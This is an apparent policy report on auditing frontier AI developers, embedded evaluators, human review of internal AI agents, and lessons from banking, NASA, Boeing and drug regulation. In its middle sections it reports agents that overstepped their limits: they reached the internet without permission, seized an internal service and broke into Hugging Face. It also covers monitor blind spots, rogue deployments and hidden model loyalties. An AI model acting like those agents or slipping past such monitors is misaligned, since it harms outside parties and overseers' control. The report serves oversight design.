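Weights, code and test results are the most dangerous to share. A company can limit the risk with sealed workspaces, time limits and monitoring of each session. OpenAI took a similar approach when it let Apollo Research, another group of evaluators, read the private reasoning of two models for a limited period and at a limited rate. If the auditors still can't see enough, professional standards allow them to give "limited assurance", which is weaker than the usual "reasonable assurance", and Gomez and colleagues want them to explain what was missing. Directors should treat limited assurance as a warning that the checks were inadequate.

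### Comparing insiders and outsiders

Internal auditors report to the directors, so the public usually learns nothing from them. Outside auditors can sometimes publish their findings. Developers already use several kinds of outside auditor, with very different levels of access to the company.

| | What they can see | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | In principle, everything | The board, or in practice the chief executive if the board leaves it to management |
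| Hired evaluators | Usually one nearly finished model and selected documents | The company, by not inviting them back |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and some staff, within agreed limits | The company, by ending the agreement or letting it lapse |
| Certifiers | Evidence about a set list of controls | The company, by choosing another firm |

In every row except the top one, the company can get rid of its examiner. Internal auditors see the most of the company and have the best protection if the board uses its powers, but the company pays their salaries and often gives them shares.

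Hired evaluators have had the least power. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Many people called this auditing, but METR rejected the word in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. Its staff had signed non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and there was no formal expectation that the results would influence the models' release.

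Another weakness is that, until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the model can't judge those. Apollo gains business if companies accept this argument, but the September incident at OpenAI, which also happened during training, supports it.

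### What the September pledges have produced

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

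By 15 October Anthropic had agreed to much stronger terms with METR. Six METR employees now have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model designs. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

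Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is creating three tiers, with METR in the top one and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after its current review. A trial period is understandable for a new partner, but it also lets the company see how critical a reviewer is before deciding how much freedom to give them.

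OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In a six-week pilot, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.

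The Apollo team alone will work about 500 days on one kind of danger, twice as many as in the hypothetical annual audit plan. Even so, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

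The rule on quoting employees could matter most. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let it publish something it learned in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a planned test to meet a deadline, and no document records this. Apollo can't report it unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so a careful reader would at least know there was a gap. But an engineer who learns that her remark will go back to the company for confirmation may decide not to make it.

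Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are good, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The announced terms support his conclusion. OpenAI presents the work as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord, which calls for an outside auditor or evaluator, a lower bar than Altman's pledge.

Anthropic's terms are closer to its promise, but six people is a small team for a company of that size. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs correctly points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He argues that six people will spend most of their time just keeping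 up with the documents. Banks also can't dismiss their examiners, whereas nothing public obliges Anthropic to keep METR.

### Who pays the examiner

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

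Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that they have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. It also notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but the people writing a severe report on Anthropic's models would know that it could hurt Accenture's sales.

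METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and donors had committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. It does accept access to models and free use of them from the companies it studies. This is a smaller conflict of interest, but it still matters because METR can do little useful evaluation without access to the newest models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

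The companies also choose their own evaluators, so they can pick lenient ones. Paying for evaluations from a common fund would help only if someone other than the companies also assigned the evaluators.

### Laws, certificates and an industry standards body

Legislators could take some of these choices away from the companies. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers, and California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors. A legal duty would stop developers from ending outside audits whenever they became inconvenient, but developers could still look for a lenient auditor unless the rules prevented that. By the ratings of Gomez and colleagues, a yearly audit of who makes decisions would stay useful, but a yearly audit of models would miss most releases unless the auditors looked back at each one. A registry would let a company's customers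 see who claims to be an auditor, but it would protect them from bad auditors only if the state also tested applicants or removed those who did poor work.

Neither internal nor outside audit can work well until people agree on what a proper audit is. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report on controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she would profit from rules requiring accredited assessors. Her objection is still sound, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both conceded that no standards exist for embedded evaluation.

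Her proposals include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, and independent review of the assessors' quality. They come from accountancy, which took decades to develop them. She also notes that an accountant may know little about how models behave and a technical evaluator little about company controls, so neither can do the whole job alone.

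Certification already provides some outside auditing. Many technology companies pay for a SOC 2 examination, in which an independent accountant reports on controls such as those for security. Desai describes a new service that combines this examination with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Retesting partly addresses the problem of results going out of date. But a customer deciding whether to trust an AI agent needs different evidence from a board deciding whether to start a training run, and a product's certificate doesn't show who could have stopped the company from building it.

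According to Asianet Newsable, which relays a report by The Information, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write the missing standards themselves through a self-regulatory organisation tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set qualifications for independent auditors and guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice. Its planners disagree about whether it should also test models alongside the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some of them think lacks the resources to test them thoroughly.

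The companies first wanted federal oversight of SAFA, but that plan stalled within the Trump administration, so SAFA would start without any. The companies understand the technology and could agree on rules faster than a legislature. But they would also decide who is qualified to criticise them, and an auditor who had upset one member would need approval from a body that member had helped set up.

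This field is small, and the scientific advisers under discussion reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would advise on the standards for her own organisation's work, and Christiano on the standards for auditing a company the foundation controls. SAFA could reduce these conflicts of interest by barring anyone from decisions about their own employer and by giving most of its votes to people with no ties to a developer or an evaluator.

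## Supervising development work done by AI agents

Directors, safety staff and auditors mostly check the work of people. An auditor can ask an engineer why she skipped a test, and the engineer has a reputation to protect and a manager who knew her schedule. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a code editor, has no such reputation or manager. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the person who set the task, the team that trained the model and the team that runs the computers can each plausibly blame another.

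Agents also produce work faster than people can read it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This follows Amdahl's law, which says that the steps you don't speed up limit how much you gain by speeding up the others. If a change takes nine hours to write and one to review, making the writing a hundred times faster cuts the job from ten hours to about 65 minutes, nearly all of it review. After that, a manager who wants more speed has to shorten the review.

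The strongest checks also tend to come at public release, long after a developer has started using the model on its own code and experiments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

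### Anthropic's figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own AI agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

The research group Epoch AI has a scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an agent does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

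Anthropic based the measurement on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic was also two months from listing its shares, so it had reasons to look both advanced and careful. Outsiders can't easily check the figures because, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly but appears not to have released a second set by early December.

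Software does nearly all the supervision. An automated monitor examines every agent action before it takes effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. By Business Today's figures, this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so a person sees roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

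### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes ten consequential actions a day, such as changing shared code or starting an expensive experiment. The company sends 1% of these actions to human reviewers, who spend ten minutes on each. That makes 3,000 reviews and 500 hours of work a day, enough for about 63 people working eight-hour days. The result depends heavily on how many actions count as consequential.

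| Consequential actions per agent per day | Reviews per day | Hours per day | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 500 | 63 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 2,500 | 313 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 625 |

If all of Anthropic's billion decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a little over 1,000 a day, so only about 1% of decisions count as consequential in the first row. Agents also work at weekends, so covering every day of the year with reviewers who each work 220 days would take about 104 people instead of 63.

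Paying the salaries would be easier than finding 104 people who can judge an unfamiliar experiment in ten minutes and keeping them attentive through 48 reviews a day when almost all of the reviews turn up nothing.

Even careful reviewers would miss most problems if the company chose the 1% at random. They would have a one in a hundred chance of seeing any single harmful action, and if an agent took 20 harmful actions, they would still see none of them about 82% of the time. A random sample is better for measuring how much the automated monitors miss, though the measurement is rough. If reviewers checked 3,000 actions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as one in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300 a day across all the agents.

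Reviewers would catch more by reading what the monitors blocked. At one block per 47,000 decisions, the monitors blocked about 21,000 in August, and about 24 people could read that many in a month at ten minutes each. The 50 cases a week that Anthropic sends to people would take one person about a day at that speed. The monitors may be good enough to justify reviewing so few cases, but their output can't prove it, because nobody sees the harmful actions they let through.

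### The Hugging Face incident inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI described its staff's response in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August. Staff had noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
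|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI doesn't describe any escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service and tightened access; tests resumed on 7 July |
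| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The information OpenAI needed didn't reach the right people. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were passing messages through a shared service, but OpenAI says this was not apparent eight days later to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI doesn't say who received the on-call staff's advice in June, who owned the test, or who could have stopped it against that advice.

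The June decision was harder to avoid at the time than it looks now, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI also says that agents' misbehaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security responder would probably ask whether an intruder had got in, while a safety researcher might ask why agents with separate tasks were cooperating. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post assigns slightly more blame by saying they "should have".

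OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for many training runs and most internal coding agents, but it didn't run them on these tests. A better default would be to monitor everything and require each exemption to have a named person's signature and an expiry date.

OpenAI then promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, monitoring now covers all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

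OpenAI says that in a simulation the new system could have warned staff more than 30 hours before the break-in. That result probably overstates the monitors' ability, because OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. An earlier alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. The September training run took place a month after OpenAI announced the 30-minute rule, yet it continued for about two and a half hours after someone began reviewing its alert. If that alert counted as severe, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

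Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that three outside researchers spent on OpenAI's premises, but they were studying the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also urged developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst. METR's main proposed questions are about the agents' "motives" and how training produced them. An investigator should ask just as carefully why the people who saw the warnings let the test continue.

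### A named owner for each group of agents

One remedy is to give every group of agents a human owner who can stop them and has to answer for what they do. The company would record the owner's name with the agents' task, tools and end date. If an agent started other agents, they would have the same owner. If the owner left without naming a substitute, the agents would stop. On 27 June this would have given the responders one person to call and left a record of that person's decision to continue.

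Ownership means less as the number of agents grows. If 1,000 employees shared Anthropic's 30,000 agents, each would own 30, and those 30 agents might together make more than 30,000 decisions a day. No owner could follow them all, and a company could end up using owners as scapegoats. It would be fairer to hold owners responsible only for what they control, such as the task, the permissions they granted, and how quickly they answered an alert.

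Owners would also see only their own agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had separate tasks and pooled their work, so each owner might have noticed only a slow test. The team that runs a shared service therefore needs the power to cut off every agent using it, regardless of owner.

### Approval before internal use

OpenAI's *AI policy window* says the company introduced a mandatory evaluation of Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, before wider internal deployment.

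An approval at that point would not have prevented the July incident. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that, CyberScoop reports, only a small number of OpenAI staff used. It did the damage while OpenAI was testing it. An approval rule therefore has to apply from the first time a model gets tools. The approver needs test results, though, and the tests involve running the model. Developers can solve this by approving in steps, starting with a few closely watched agents in an isolated system and adding more as the evidence comes in.

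Approvals can also go out of date without anyone changing the model. A company might approve an assistant for 40 engineers and end up with thousands of agents working overnight, which nobody approved. Each approval should state a maximum number of agents and lapse when the company exceeds it.

Staff who find the rule slow will be tempted to call ordinary work a "test", and there is little outside pressure to stop them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the July breach.

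METR wants outsiders to assess developers' internal use of AI periodically, whether or not a release is coming. Its own pilot shows the limits of relying on voluntary participation. Companies could withdraw without the public learning of it at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and they could redact what they had shared. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

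### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that work towards such cases, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes. The guidelines cover training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its process.

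A safety case for a large run might rest on three claims: the model can't reach the internet, monitors would notice if it did, and staff would then stop it in time. Suppose the isolation fails in one run in 100, the monitors notice 95% of failures, and staff stop 90% of the noticed failures in time. Then about one run in 690 ends in an escape that nobody stops. If staff wrongly believe that the run stops automatically, as they did in September, and so act in time on only half of the alerts, the figure becomes one in 190. The risk more than triples although the model and software are the same, so a good safety case needs evidence from drills as well as from technical tests.

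These calculations assume that the layers fail independently, which may be false. An agent capable enough to get past the isolation may also be better at avoiding the monitors, and OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks full implementation would put the company "miles ahead" of present practice but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

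The people who know enough to write the case for a training run are also the people who want it, and they can choose favourable numbers. A separate safety function could write the best argument against the run, and the head of safety could decide between the two. This would add work to a process that is already slow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security has significantly delayed its research.

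A developer that bears these costs alone may fall behind a less careful one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed a shared rule that would address this problem, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Every company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

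It also relies mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without approaching the limit.

### Keeping a few people from commanding agents unseen

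Until now, an executive who wanted to use a company's models for serious wrongdoing, such as spying on a rival or rigging an election, has needed employees to do the work, and some of them would refuse or tell a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, build hidden loyalties into models that other people rely on, or keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves. In the extreme case, a very small group could seize control of a state.

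In one of Anthropic's scenarios, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). A model may refuse some orders, but its refusal is a weaker check than an employee's. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to take part in the July break-in, and it went on without them.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, test models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems. In practice, a company could record every instruction that anyone, including the chief executive, gives to a large group of agents, and let its internal auditors read all the records. It could also require two people from different departments to approve any large group of agents that runs without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing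 agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. OpenAI proposed this for investigating incidents, but it would help here too.

A company could reasonably ask why it should spend money on this problem now, since nobody has shown that an executive at a frontier developer has tried anything like this. But the rules cost little, and executives have less reason to resist them before they have something to hide. Some secrecy is legitimate, such as when agents help with a merger or a theft investigation. The company could seal those records and let the auditors open them after a fixed time.

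The rules are hardest to enforce against the company's leaders. The chief executive may be able to dismiss the auditors or order the system's administrators to exempt a project. With this many agents, the company also needs AI to read the records, and a leader who could build a hidden loyalty into one model could build it into the monitor too. Outside evaluators with their own monitors and a copy of the records would be harder to deceive. But each extra copy makes the records easier to steal, and developers can currently end the evaluators' access at any time.

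## Evidence from banks, spaceflight and aircraft makers

So far, the argument for separate safety staff, strong committees and audit has rested on people's incentives and a few incidents at AI companies. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades. There are enough banks, and they lose money often enough, for researchers to study them statistically. There are fewer cases from spaceflight, aircraft and medicines, but investigators have described them in great detail.

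### Banks with strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. They used public filings to score each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent director on it had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

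They compared these scores with tail risk, defined as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) had 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. This is equivalent to an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%, a real but modest difference. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks whose scores had been one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% lower tail risk, and high-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and better profits.

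Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not be what reduces the risk. To test this, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a cautious culture. They also predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size. The link held in both tests, but they still consider it very difficult to separate the effect of stronger controls from that of a change in a bank's appetite for risk.

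They also found that banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade, and didn't strengthen them any faster. This suggests that a bad scare may not reform a company.

### Banks that appointed a chief risk officer

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, the study examined the derivatives that the 157 largest US banks held between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps. These can be hard to get out of, and they expose a bank to losses if the other party can't pay.

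The same banks were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. This strengthens the study, because a bank that was merely trading more would probably have bought more of everything. The researchers' best-known example, JPMorgan, is weaker because the whole market was booming at the time. According to figures in Newswise (2017), the bank's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008.

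Pernell and her colleagues suggest two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and won it back by promising to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, so they already favoured derivatives when they took up their new posts. Their appointment may also have led other managers to relax, believing that someone else was looking after risk. Critics of the Three Lines Model worry that it creates the same false sense of security.

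### Why both findings can be true

Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the officer had. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, banks had a chief risk officer in 80.6% of the yearly observations, but the officer held executive rank in only 40.2%, about half as many. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so merely having one can't explain why some banks did better than others in the crisis.

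The studies also measure different outcomes. A bank can hold more swaps and still have smaller losses on bad days if the swaps offset other risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions. Some banks may have hired risk managers because they were planning to take more risk, which would produce part of Pernell's result even if the officers had no influence.

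People with the same title also understood the job differently. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Anette Mikes of Harvard Business School found that some risk teams wanted to advise on important business decisions as experts, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. Neither role includes a right to refuse a trade.

### Banks that the law forced to reorganise

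The closest thing to an experiment came from the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and its rules also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 banks that had to create or upgrade a committee with 38 whose committees already complied.

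The banks became less risky after the law, but those that had to change improved no more than the others. The researchers also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion line, and again found no effect from the committee. Banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up with more volatile share prices than the comparison group, by 23% of the typical level. However, that result rests on only four banks, and it disappeared when the researchers measured risk by the banks' expected chance of default or their use of derivatives instead.

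Fourteen banks may also be too few to reveal a benefit as modest as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they can't judge committees that banks set up by choice. They suggest that some banks may have created the post or the committee without giving it any power. Some banks may also have taken more risk because they felt better supervised.

This is the best available evidence on whether lawmakers should require AI developers to have a safety committee, and it is discouraging. Dodd-Frank required a committee with an independent chair and a member with experience of managing risk, and it required the committee to meet at least four times a year. These rules do not give the committee power to stop a trade.

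JPMorgan had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when traders in its London office lost $6 billion (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). US Senate investigators later counted more than 330 breaches of risk limits and warning levels at the unit responsible in the first four months of that year. The bank's systems kept producing warnings, but the trading continued. The bank also adopted a new model that roughly halved the unit's measured risk.

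### NASA after Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the request. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed the organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the commission that investigated described a "silent safety" system that lacked money, staff, independence and authority. The Board expected to find a much stronger system 17 years later, but it found only remnants of a good safety programme. The shuttle programme paid for much of the checking of its own flights. During Columbia's last flight, worried engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe,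 when the programme should have had to prove that it was safe.

After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but the reform went no further, and the office lacked direct authority over the staff who checked the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. Money was part of the problem. Warwick, reporting the findings for Flight International, noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

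The investigators wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority with "complete control" over the shuttle's specifications, requirements and waivers, according to the executive summary on Spaceflight Now. Waivers are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. A separate safety organisation would have direct authority over safety staff at every level. Control of the waivers may matter most, because a strict requirement has little effect if the people trying to meet a launch date can excuse themselves from it. An AI developer's safety framework has the same weakness when the executives who want an exception also decide whether to grant it.

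The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the changes it recommended would be "internally resisted", and NASA took several years to settle on its version of them. In 2003 NASA created an engineering and safety centre, funded by headquarters, that could examine problems in any programme. In early 2005 it gave technical authority to its chief engineer. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, then spread that authority across NASA's field centres, outside the programmes' chain of command.

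The new arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer and the head of safety both formally recorded that it was not, because more foam might come off the tank. Griffin overruled them. They didn't appeal, partly because a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter at the International Space Station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

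The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since even risky flights usually end well. But he had to overrule two named senior people, and the public knew about it before the launch. In 2003 the engineers' doubts had never reached anyone as open objections from named senior people.

The shuttle's 22 flights without another loss after Columbia are weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of completing 22 more flights safely without changing anything. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so even a longer run of safe flights wouldn't have shown how much the new organisational structure contributed.

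### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes. The case settled for $237.5 million.

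In 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee. The company also set up a company-wide safety organisation and had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of the aircraft businesses. This is close to the mixed arrangement for placing AI safety staff.

Congress ordered a panel of outside experts to examine the results, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, published their report in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Staff at several sites doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation.

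The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's reorganisation had changed who they reported to and made it harder for managers to interfere with them, but managers could still affect their pay and their place in the order for furloughs.

Seven weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed it at Boeing's factory to repair something nearby and hadn't put back the bolts that held it. Boeing had no record of the removal, so nobody knew to check the bolts.

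More than four years after the changes, Boeing's leaders still saw safety differently from the people who built the aircraft. This doesn't prove that the reorganisation was useless, because the panel had no comparable survey from before the crashes, and the company may have been worse in 2018.

### Medicines and the legal power to refuse

Drug makers have the strongest safety function because US regulations require every drug factory to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. If a company breaks the manufacturing rules, its drugs are legally adulterated even if nothing is physically wrong with them. A manager who ships a batch the unit has rejected is therefore breaking the law, and inspectors can discover this from the batch records.

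The EU goes further by putting the duty on an individual. A drug maker must employ a Qualified Person, who needs specified scientific training and experience and is named on the manufacturing licence. That person certifies each batch before the company can sell it, and regulators can suspend someone who fails in the job. A chief executive can dismiss a Qualified Person but would need another to certify batches.

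These powers do stop bad products. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson announced that a batch of its Covid-19 vaccine ingredient, made by a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, in Baltimore, had failed quality checks. Press reports said the batch would have supplied about 15 million doses. It never went into vials. The power to reject it protected patients but did not fix the factory's deeper problems, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had gone to waste.

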